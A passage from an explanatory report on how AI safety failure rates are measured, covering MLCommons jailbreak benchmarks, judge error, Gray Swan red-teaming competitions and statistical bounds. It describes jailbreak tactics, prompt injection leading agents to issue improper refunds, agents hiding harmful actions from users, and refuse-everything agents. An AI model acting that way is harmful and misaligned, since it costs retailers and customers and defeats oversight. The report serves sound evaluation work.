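MLCommons presents its English results on the page *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which warns that the tests "only have negative predictive power". A bad grade is evidence of a problem, but a good grade means only that the testers did not find a critical weakness.

MLCommons publishes the names and grades of systems, which is more than AIUC-1's certified companies usually disclose. For example, Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation is graded "Very Good", and Gemma 2 9b is graded "Good". The list leaves out models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that met the criteria for inclusion, because their providers either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Providers that expect a poor grade have the most reason to refuse, so the published grades may be better than those of chatbots in general.

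MLCommons also separates bare models from systems that include filters or other safeguards. This matters if a vendor quotes a grade for the model inside its product. Mistral Large's "Very Good" grade covers the model with its moderation, so a vendor that uses the model without that moderation cannot rely on the grade.

The retailer would learn little about refunds even from a grade for the right configuration, because AILuminate covers only the text a chatbot writes. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, a separate group is developing a reliability standard for agents.

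### The resilience gap

The prompts in AILuminate's safety test contain only simple tricks. In October 2025, MLCommons released a draft benchmark, version 0.5, to measure how much worse systems behave when a user tries known jailbreaks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define its main result as

resilience gap = pass rate without attack − pass rate under attack

The testers start with 1,200 prompts from AILuminate's practice set, spread over the same twelve categories. They send each prompt to the system unchanged and have a judge score the reply. A program then rewrites every prompt using each of several publicly known tactics, such as role play or translation into another language, and the testers send the new versions. The judge and the grading rule stay the same, so the comparison should isolate the effect of the attacks.

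A chatbot with a smaller gap between its plain and adversarial pass rates can still fail more often on both kinds of test. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that passes 95% of plain tests and 80% of adversarial tests has a gap of 15 points, while one that passes 70% and 65% has a gap of only 5. A buyer therefore needs both pass rates as well as the gap.

Goel and colleagues tested 39 text models. On average, the models passed 79.9% of the plain tests and 60.1% of the tests under attack, a gap of 19.8 points. Their average failure rate roughly doubled, from 20% to 40%. The gap was widest for hate, at 25.7 points, and narrowest for sexual content, at 6.4 points. The models already failed about 41% of the plain tests on sexual content. For indiscriminate weapons, the pass rate fell from 79.9% to 56.4%.

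In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, all 39 models scored worse under attack than without it. Thirty-five received a lower grade, and six of those fell by two grades. No model did better than "Good" under attack, and "Good" was not a demanding standard. The benchmark's cut-offs imply a reference system that commits violations in about 15.4% of its replies, so a model could earn a "Good" while failing up to 23.1% of the tests.

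All 39 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and MLCommons did not name them. The team chose models it could test quickly and skipped any that did not run properly. The averages for these models are therefore a poor guide to chatbots in general.

The choice of tactics affects the results too. Two tactics had a large effect and one had almost none, but the benchmark gives each the same weight. Suppose a tester uses ten tactics, of which two succeed 80% of the time and eight succeed 5% of the time. The model's failure rate is 20%. If the tester adds ten more tactics that succeed 5% of the time, the rate falls to 12.5%, but the model is no safer, because an attacker who knows one of the two best tactics still succeeds 80% of the time.

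### How much of the gap comes from the judge?

For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons replaced its group of judges with a single language model, partly because some of the judges could not process the longest attacks. Goel and colleagues tested five candidates on 921 items with known answers, which they altered with every attack tactic. The model they chose missed 17.1% of the violations and flagged 29.7% of the harmless replies. The others were less balanced: one flagged almost no harmless replies but missed 85% of the violations, and another missed only 11% but flagged three-quarters of the harmless replies.

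If the judge's measured error rates held for the 39 models, their true failure rate under attack would be about half the reported one. The judge flagged about 40 of every 100 replies, but only about 19 would be real violations. It would catch 16 of those 19 and wrongly flag 24 of the 81 harmless replies.

The same error rates cannot apply to the plain prompts. A judge that flagged 29.7% of harmless replies would flag at least that share of any set of replies, and this judge flagged only 20% of the replies to plain prompts. Perhaps it makes more false alarms when the reply follows an attack, or the 921 items were harder to judge than most replies. If attacks do cause more false alarms, part of the resilience gap comes from the judge's errors. All 39 models did worse under attack, but this does little to rule out that explanation because the same judge scored them all. Jailbreaks certainly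 work against many models, but 19.8 points is only a rough estimate of how much they weakened these ones.

In its questions and answers about version 0.5, MLCommons lists error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions" among the limitations. Goel and colleagues also say the grades are not an assessment of risk. They reason that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so any number of violations above zero could represent nearly the same level of risk. This goes too far for the retailer's refunds, where ten improper payments cost more than one, but it is much closer to the truth for a catastrophic failure.

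### A newer method without new results

Version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark appears to be the latest release with results. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 it still listed the benchmark as a version 0.5 draft. In February it published version 0.7, which consists of a taxonomy of attacks and a method for building future tests. MLCommons (2026) states in the announcement that version 0.7 is not a benchmark release.

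Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) held back new scores in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* because nobody had measured how reliable the judge was for each family of attacks. They could not tell whether the judge was weak in general or only on particular attacks, and they thought that publishing comparisons between models could therefore mislead readers. For the next benchmark, they want to check the judge separately on each attack family.

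One taxonomy classifies attacks by how a prompt manipulates the model, regardless of the harm the attacker intends. For example, prompts in one family directly tell the model to override its rules, and prompts in another hide the request in a code or unusual formatting. Every prompt belongs to exactly one category, which should make it easier to tell whether a better score comes from a safer model or from a different mix of attacks. The categories should also help an auditor see which kinds of attack a test left out.

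Maple and colleagues deliberately leave several kinds of attack out of the planned benchmark, including attacks that unfold over a conversation and prompt injections that arrive through tools or retrieved documents. The benchmark would therefore not cover the fake notice in the retailer's order record, which costs the retailer $180.

### Certificates that contain no failure rate

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company must show an auditor that it has a working system for setting policies, assessing risks, choosing safeguards and correcting faults. MLCommons (2026), in announcing a new assurance programme, points out that such standards do not specify the measurements needed to show that a model performs within acceptable limits.

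Goel and colleagues suggest how a company could add measurements of its own. It could set a maximum resilience gap for each hazard and refuse to release a system that exceeds it. It could record which safeguards it chose and why, then test again after each model update or when a new class of attack appears. An auditor could check that the company had done all this.

The company would still set its own limit on failures. One certified retailer might accept a 1% failure rate for improper refunds and another 10%, even if both had assessed the risk, documented the decision and followed their own procedures. A customer who saw only the certificates could not tell which retailer's agent was safer.

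Certifying how a company manages its AI does have an advantage over testing the AI. A failure rate describes a system on the day of the test, whereas a company with good procedures is more likely to notice and fix weaknesses that appear later. The retailer would benefit from knowing both how often the agent fails and whether anyone at the vendor is watching for failures, but this kind of certificate provides some evidence only about the second.

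MLCommons hopes to connect the two approaches. Its programme, supported by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, would offer developers private testing and summarise the results in a "risk label" for non-specialists. AILuminate's results contain nothing about exposure or severity, so they don't justify the name "risk label".

### What the schemes test and publish

| Scheme | Unit tested | Tests per category | Pass rule | Retest interval | What is published |
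|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A vendor's agent, with its tools | Varies; ElevenLabs reports 5,835 in 14 categories | No numerical pass mark in the July 2026 text | At least every three months | The certificate and sometimes the number of tests |
| AILuminate safety v1.0 | A general-purpose chatbot | 1,000 | None; five grades, mostly relative to a reference | Left to the user | Grades for named systems, except those that opted out |
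| AILuminate jailbreak v0.5 | A general-purpose chatbot | About 100 prompts, each rewritten with every tactic | None; the same five grades and a resilience gap | Left to the user | Anonymous grades and average scores |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | None prescribed | Conformity with the standard's requirements | Set by the organisation | No failure rates |

The table does not show which scheme is strictest, because a thousand single messages from naive users could be easier to withstand than a hundred attempts by a skilled red team. A buyer also cannot rank an AIUC-1 certificate against a "Very Good" from AILuminate, since an agent could deserve one, both or neither.

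Categories with similar names may also cover different failures. AILuminate's privacy category covers whether a chatbot writes out sensitive personal information. AIUC-1's tests of tool calls include whether an agent opens records it has no right to see, which it could do without repeating them to the user. A 1% failure rate on each test would therefore not mean that the two systems protect privacy equally well.

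Attack success rates also depend on the length of the conversation. Cisco (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over several turns and found that success rates for the same model differed by as much as 55 percentage points. The size and direction of the difference varied by model, so no standard correction can convert a single-message rate into a rate for longer conversations.

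Readers can compare a model's two grades in AILuminate's jailbreak benchmark, subject to the judge's errors, because both grades use the same reference and judge. The model's grade in AILuminate's original safety test came from a different reference and a different group of judges, so a model that was "Good" in that test and "Fair" on the jailbreak benchmark's plain prompts may not have become less safe.

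## What exactly does a failure rate count?

Suppose two vendors each offer the retailer a customer-service agent, and one reports a failure rate of 1.4% for improper refunds while the other reports 4.3%. Both figures could describe identical results, even though the first agent looks better. Each vendor may have tested 139 goals, such as getting a refund on someone else's order, with three attempts at each, and found that the agent failed once on each of six goals. The first vendor counted 6 failures in 417 attempts (1.4%), and the second counted 6 failures in 139 goals (4.3%).

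Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. As in their comparison with a drug trial, a reported rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the goals attackers pursue, the conditions they work under and the criterion for success. The conditions include how many tries an attacker gets, what the attacker knows and how the operator has configured the system. If s(R; P) is the verdict a perfect judge would give on the response R to a request P, then for a single attempt

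true rate = Pr[s(R; P) = 1], with P drawn at random from the attackers' goals

Testers have only a real judge's verdicts on the requests they managed to assemble. Two reported rates can therefore be used to compare systems only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the tests measure both well. More testing does not help when the probabilities are of different outcomes, just as adding patients to a drug trial would not make it fair to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

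Giving two systems the same tests does not guarantee a fair comparison. If one developer had trained its model on the test prompts, the two scores would not measure the same thing. A retailer in Canada would need different prompts in English and French, but could still compare the results if both sets used the same definition of failure.

### Attempts and goals

Despite its name, an attack success rate in a research paper is usually the share of goals that attackers reached, and they may have had many tries at each. A system that fails on any one attempt with probability p resists k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. As with the retailer's data breach, the chance of at least one failure is therefore

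1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, a single attempt succeeds one time in 100, but 392 attempts succeed at least once with probability 98%.

The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. They reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. Their method collected eight responses at each of 49 model settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The rival method got one response per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell from the two rates which method is better.

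They then tested how much the extra tries mattered by sending 100 harmful prompts to two older models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, and collecting 49 responses to each prompt at each of the 49 settings. About 20% of individual responses succeeded at all but the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the output became more random.

The two measures diverged because randomness spread the failures over more prompts. Some prompts that had almost always caused a failure did so less often, while others that had never caused one began to do so occasionally. A prompt that goes from no chance of causing a failure to a 2% chance per try has a 63% chance of causing at least one in 49 tries, while a prompt that falls from 90% to 80% per try is still almost certain to cause at least one.

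Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at twice the highest randomness setting that Huang and colleagues had used. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different judges, but it suggests that much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness came from repeated tries.

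Changing the number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on a small model. The first succeeded on 32% of goals with one response per goal, and the second on 64% with up to 25. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses per goal, the first attack's rate rose to 66% and the second's fell to 16%. They also reduced the number of separate searches the second attack could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

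A buyer who knows only the average failure rate per attempt cannot work out the rate for many attempts, because that rate also depends on how the failures are spread over the goals. All three hypothetical agents in this table fail 1% of single attempts.

| How the agent's failures are spread | Goals reached in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 98% |
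| Half the goals succeed 2% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| One goal in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this spread from repeated attempts at each goal. Using 100 attempts per goal, its method predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. Testers can use this approach only if they keep the results for each goal, because an overall pass rate omits them.

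Researchers can also use a stricter definition of success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal only if every attempt at it succeeds. If an attack works half the time, five attempts would give a success rate of 97% under the usual rule, which requires only one success, and 3% under this one.

For the retailer, the right count depends on the kind of loss. The rate per attempt suits improper refunds, because their losses add up. For theft of the customer database, the retailer needs the chance of at least one failure in as many tries as the thief can make. The retailer can partly control the number of tries. If it locks an account after five suspicious requests, a thief with a 1% chance per try has about a 5% chance per account, though the thief may be able to open more accounts.

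### Several rates from one competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in March and April 2025 in which people attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 simulated deployments. They caused more than 62,000 policy violations and succeeded against every model on every behaviour the organisers set as a target.

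In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou (2025) put the frequency at one violation in 25 chats, or 4%. The paper's totals give about 3.4%, and the talk's own totals, 60,000 violations in more than two million chats, give at most 3%. The paper also reports an average success rate of 12.7%, which it defines as a share of user sessions. This figure may be higher because some sessions contained several attempts, or because of how the organisers averaged across models.

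A vendor could thus describe the same competition with a failure rate of 3.4%, 4%, 12.7% or 100%. The 100% figure is calculated per behaviour, and it is the most useful to someone worried about a single disastrous attack, because a motivated crowd successfully attacked every agent within a month. The per-chat figures depend heavily on how participants spent their time, as they would in any open-ended search for faults.

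The organisers later reran a selection of the successful attacks under more uniform conditions. The models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one query per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the rates are higher than a random set of attacks would produce.

A later Gray Swan competition shows the same contrast for individual models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5%, a 17-fold difference. The difference is less than threefold when counted by behaviour, because participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37 behaviours and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37. Developers have since replaced both models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition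 up to August 2026.

The success rate here also depended on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, read the response and decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the chats but 12.8% of the submissions. The lower rate counts every unsubmitted attack as a pass, although nobody had judged it.

This competition also defined a successful attack more narrowly than a retailer might assume. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time but met the remaining criteria in only about half of those cases, which brought its rate down to 8.5%. An agent that sent $180 to a thief's card and mentioned the refund to the customer would therefore pass. The customer might then raise the alarm, but the retailer would still have lost the money.

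### False alarms from the judge

So far the judge has made no mistakes. Real judges make two kinds of error, and a tester can describe them with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. Real failures make up a fraction of the tests equal to the true rate, and the judge flags TPR of them. Acceptable responses make up the rest, and the judge flags FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives

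observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an agent actually fails 0.1% of tests, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. Most people would call that a good judge. In 100,000 tests, the expected results are as follows.

| | Judge flags a failure | Judge records a pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable responses | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
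| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The observed rate is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true one, and only about 8% of the flagged responses are real failures. The judge rarely flags an acceptable response, but acceptable responses outnumber failures a thousand to one. An agent that never failed would still have an observed failure rate of 1%. Making this agent ten times safer would lower its observed rate only from 1.09% to 1.01%.

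Judges in actual use can be much worse than this. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed that 1,437 (about 22%) were harmful and rejected the other 5,205. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its description of the scores fits the counts.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on a balanced set of these responses. This was a hard test, because each response either had already fooled one judge or was truly harmful.

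Repeated attempts increase false positives as well as real failures. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1%, given 50 independent chances per goal, would wrongly count 39.5% of goals as reached even if no attack worked. They also asked an older model to answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. It had counted incoherent text as a success because the text contained no refusal. Two other automated judges found successes for 80% and 50% of the requests, and one researcher's informal reading found them for about 42%.

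Judge error often affects systems unequally, which can distort comparisons between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. If the judge tends to miss failures in one system and raise false alarms about the other, the observed failure rates can be 46% and 60%. They also cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. Claude Haiku failed less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the judge was a fixed rule (24% against 40%), but more often when the judge was an AI (64% against 36%). A vendor that quotes a judge's accuracy should therefore have measured it on responses from the agent it is selling.

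### Correcting the observed rate

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned round:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose an AI judge with the error rates above checks the retailer's agent for invented store policies and flags 6 of 417 answers, or 1.44%. The corrected rate is (1.44% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.5%, which is roughly two real failures. If the judge had flagged only three answers, the formula would have given a negative rate. The tester could then conclude only that the judge had flagged no more answers than it would for an agent with no faults.

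To find the judge's error rates, people must label responses that the judge has also scored. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for combining the uncertainty from those labels with that from the test itself. In one of its examples, with a much less accurate judge, people had to label about 200 responses to narrow the range for the true rate to ten percentage points, even with an unlimited number of tests.

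Measuring rare failures takes far more labels than that. If people label 1,000 acceptable responses to measure an FPR of 1%, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. That error is three times the example's true failure rate of 0.1%, so the correction could not distinguish that agent from one that never fails. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected rates become unstable when the labelled set is small and can be biased when the labelled responses differ from those in the test.

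When failures are rare, it is usually better to have people read everything the judge flagged. In the example above, they would read 1,089 responses instead of 100,000 and could remove most of the 999 false alarms. People make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its team checked 90 of the hired reviewers' labels and agreed with 95% of them. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms and wrongly dismissed 5% of the real failures, about 135 flagged responses would remain, of which about 85 would be real. Having a second person read those 135 would take little time.

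A second AI judge is cheaper still, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, calculate that adding an independent second judge could raise the share of flagged attacks that are real from 14% to 57%. They add that two judges built by prompting the same underlying model may fail on the same responses, so the second would add little or nothing.

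### Failures behind a clean result

Reading the flagged responses doesn't reveal the failures that the judge missed. If an agent fails five of its 417 tests for data leakage and the judge misses all five, the vendor can report that it observed no failures. One candidate judge that MLCommons tried for its jailbreak benchmark missed 85% of violations. If its errors were independent, it would have a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of missing all five.

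A judge's errors are often not independent, because it can miss a whole type of failure. If the judge reads only the agent's replies, the agent could send money to a thief in 40 of the 417 tests without mentioning it and still have a pass rate of 100%. Running more tests would not correct this error, though it would make the result look more convincing.

When failures are rare, having people read a sample of the passes is a poor way to check how many the judge missed. In the example of 100,000 tests, the judge passed 98,911 responses, of which 10 were real failures. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen passes would have about a 90% chance of finding none of them. Even if the judge had missed half of the 100 real failures, the chance of finding none would still be about 60%. The human check in *A Coin Flip for Safety* covered only flagged responses, partly because reading passes would have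 used up the labelling budget, so it does not show how many harmful responses the judge missed.

A tester can learn more about the judge by giving it responses that people have identified as failures and counting how many it flags. These should include every type of failure the test is meant to find, especially those that don't show up in the agent's reply. For tool calls, testers can avoid many judging errors by applying a fixed rule to the record of actions.

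A failure rate can leave out failures that the judge never evaluated. Noumi and colleagues found that PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming tool, could record an attempt as unsuccessful when the scorer had been unable to evaluate it, for example because of an error or a blocked response. They expect successful attacks to be overrepresented among these cases, because a provider's filter is most likely to block a response that is harmful. If 30 of the retailer's 417 tests ended this way and the judge flagged 6 of the others, the failure rate would be 1.4% with the 30 counted as passes and 8.6% with them counted as failures. A vendor should report the 30 separately so that a buyer can see this range.

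### Tests whose answers break no rule

A failure rate can mislead even with a perfect judge if the test asks for something the system is allowed to do. Chu and colleagues wrote the 160 prompts in the repeated-sampling test to violate the usage policies of major AI providers. They found that models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak, and with as many as 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

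Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for two OpenAI models on prompts about political activities. A close review of the ten prompts in that category found that a full answer would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model could do something forbidden, such as writing campaign material, without asking it to do so, and a model can answer "yes" without writing any. The 83% from the repeated-sampling test came from the same 160 prompts, so it probably overstates how often the model did something harmful.

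Invalid tests can make the retailer's agent look either worse or better than it is. Suppose that 40 of the 417 tests for out-of-scope answers ask about product safety, which the retailer wants its agent to discuss. If the agent answers all 40 and also fails 6 of the valid tests, its reported failure rate will be 11%, when the correct figure is 6 in 377, or 1.6%. Now suppose that 200 of the tests for unsafe tool calls try to make the agent issue gift cards, which it has no tool to do. The agent will pass all 200. If it fails 6 of the other 217 tests, its correct failure rate is 2.8%, but the vendor would report 1.4%.

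A buyer should also be careful about comparing failure rates across categories, even when every test is valid. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers rarely make the attacks in different categories equally difficult, so one category may be a much harder test than another. If the retailer's agent fails 1% of tests for data leakage and 5% for offensive language, it is not necessarily better at protecting data than at avoiding offensive language. The comparison would be sound if the tests in both categories reflected the attacks the agent faces in real use.

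### Passing by refusing everything

An agent that refuses every request is useless, but it will pass almost any adversarial test because it will never issue an improper refund, leak a customer's address or give medical advice. A chatbot that refused all 12,000 prompts in the AILuminate benchmark should be graded "Excellent" under the benchmark's rules. AIUC-1's six testing requirements also concern things an agent should not do. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusing harmful prompts, and that researchers increasingly question this.

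A tester therefore needs to report a second rate, the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses. Suppose the vendor offers the retailer two versions of the same agent. Suppose also that the agent will receive 10,000 legitimate refund requests and 200 fraud attempts each month, and that an improper refund costs $50 on average.

| | Standard version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on attacks | 1.4% | 0.5% |
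| Legitimate requests refused | 1% | 8% |
| Cost of improper refunds per month | $140 | $50 |
| Legitimate customers refused per month | 100 | 800 |

The cautious version is almost three times as safe, judged by the failure rate alone. It saves the retailer $90 a month but turns away 700 more customers who were entitled to a refund. The retailer might still choose it if fraud became far more common, or if the agent could hand doubtful cases to staff instead of refusing them.

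The legitimate requests in such a test should include some that look like attacks. A customer whose card has expired may reasonably ask for a refund to a new one, and an agent that has learned to block every mention of a new card will refuse. Easy questions about opening hours would not reveal this failure. Refusals can also cause harm, for instance if a customer asks whether a heater is on a recall list and the agent declines to discuss safety.

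Legitimate requests also help a tester check that the agent was working. If the refund tool was offline during the test, the agent would have passed every attack on that tool, for a failure rate of zero. A tester who mixed in ordinary refund requests would notice that none of them went through.

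## How much does a test with no failures show?

Suppose the retailer's agent passes all 417 tests for data leakage and the judge has made no mistakes. An agent that leaked data once in a million attempts would almost certainly pass them all too, and one that leaked data once in 200 attempts would do so about one time in eight. Passing every test therefore cannot show that the true failure rate is zero. It can rule out high failure rates, and passing a larger number of tests can rule out lower ones.

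### The highest rate that fits a clean result

The standard calculation uses the binomial model, which treats a set of tests like repeated tosses of a biased coin. Every test has the same probability p of ending in failure, no result affects any other, and the tester fixes the number of tests, n, in advance. The tests can differ in difficulty as long as the tester draws them at random from a larger pool, and p is then the failure rate over the whole pool. The chance of exactly k failures is

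Pr(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k tests out of n. With no failures, this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of passing n tests in a row. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent passes all 417 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.72%. An agent with any higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

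The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) used it to warn surgeons about published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

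| Clean tests | Upper bound | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 417 | 0.72% | 0.72% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

The first two rows are the smallest and largest categories in the Cloud Security Alliance's RiskRubric suite. Passing 12 out of 12 tests does not rule out a failure rate of one in five.

The 95% describes the method. If testers used it repeatedly, at most 5% of their bounds would fall below the true failure rate. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this agent fails less than 0.72% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people commonly read confidence intervals that way. To get such a probability, the risk team would need to say how likely it thought each possible failure rate was before the test.

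The upper bound is not a best estimate either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a new contrast agent for X-rays. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. A hospital that used 1.8% as its estimate would conclude that the new agent was twelve times as dangerous, even though no patient had yet had a serious reaction to it. Winkler and colleagues instead assume that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, and estimate a rate of 0.022%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in trials, and that the rule can make a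 side effect look more common than it is.

When a test finds no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the starting assumption. For the retailer's 417 clean tests, assuming beforehand that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.24%. Another common starting assumption gives 0.12%. Both are well below 0.72%, so a risk team that multiplies the 0.72% by exposure and severity will get a pessimistic figure for expected loss. That figure is useful for checking whether the company could afford the loss, but it is probably too high for a budget.

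Vendors sometimes report a failure rate with error bars, but the most common formula for these doesn't work when there are no failures. It estimates the uncertainty as √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed failure rate and n is the number of tests. This is zero when r is zero, so a vendor that ran only 12 tests and saw no failures would report "0% ± 0%". The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the results, has the same defect because resampling results with no failures never produces one. In simulations of small evaluations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that nominal 95% intervals from the bootstrap contained the true value only about 83% of the time.

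### Results with some failures

Clopper and Pearson published the exact method for results with failures in 1934. It applies the same reasoning as before, but to the chance of seeing k failures *or fewer*. The upper bound is the value of p that satisfies

Pr(0) + Pr(1) + … + Pr(k) = 0.05

The agent failed 6 of 417 tests of unsafe tool calls, so its observed failure rate is 1.4%, and the upper bound is 2.8%. If the true rate were 2.8%, the agent would fail about 12 of the tests on average and have only a 5% chance of failing six or fewer. For k failures in n tests, the spreadsheet formula for the upper bound is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k), which here is BETA.INV(0.95, 7, 411).

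Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximate method, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For a one-sided bound on a result with no failures, however, the exact method seems better. Wilson's upper bound for 417 tests with no failures is 0.64%, but an agent with that failure rate would pass all 417 tests 6.7% of the time, slightly more often than the intended 5%.

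Each failure increases the number of tests needed to show that the failure rate is below a given limit. To show that it is below 1%, a tester needs 299 tests with no failures, 473 with one failure, or 1,182 with six. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems that learn by trial and error, points out that this number grows rapidly as the observed rate nears the limit. If the agent fails 0.8% of its tests, the tester needs nearly 7,000 tests to show that the true rate is below 1%.

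### Fourteen categories at once

A risk team that reads 14 separate bounds has 14 chances of being misled. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is just above 0.72% in every category. Each category then has a 5% chance of showing no failures, and if the categories are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one will show none. The team would wrongly conclude that the rate in that category was below 0.72%.

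The usual correction divides the permitted error among the categories. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses it to certify several parts of a system together, testing each of J parts at an error level of δ/J so that the total chance of any false certification is at most δ. With 14 categories, each gets 5%/14, or about 0.36%, and the bound for 417 clean tests becomes

1 − (0.05/14)^(1/417) ≈ 1.34%

The correction works even if results in different categories are related. Its price is a bound almost twice as high.

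The team needs this correction if it will rely on whichever categories show no failures. If it had decided beforehand to rely on the results only if all 14 categories showed no failures, the 0.72% limit would hold for all of them at once, because any category with a higher failure rate would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

A vendor might prefer to pool the categories. If all 5,835 tests had no failures, the upper bound would be 0.051%, or about 1 in 1,950. This bounds the agent's average failure rate across the 14 categories, weighted equally. An agent that failed 0.72% of the time on data leakage and never on anything else would have an average rate of 0.051%, so the pooled bound is consistent with a leakage rate 14 times as high.

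Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat sub-tasks separately because results from different sub-tasks don't come from a common distribution. The pooled bound is still correct for how often the agent fails on a test picked at random from the suite. But the tester decided how many tests to put in each category, so the average is weak evidence of how often the agent would fail with a retailer's customers. A retailer worried about leaks needs the leakage figure.

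### Tests built from the same template

All these bounds assume that each test adds new information, but many test suites, including AIUC's library, contain several versions of the same attack. An agent that resists one version will probably resist the others, so 25 versions of one attack provide less information than 25 unrelated attacks.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that question people in groups, such as households. If each template has m variants, then

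design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

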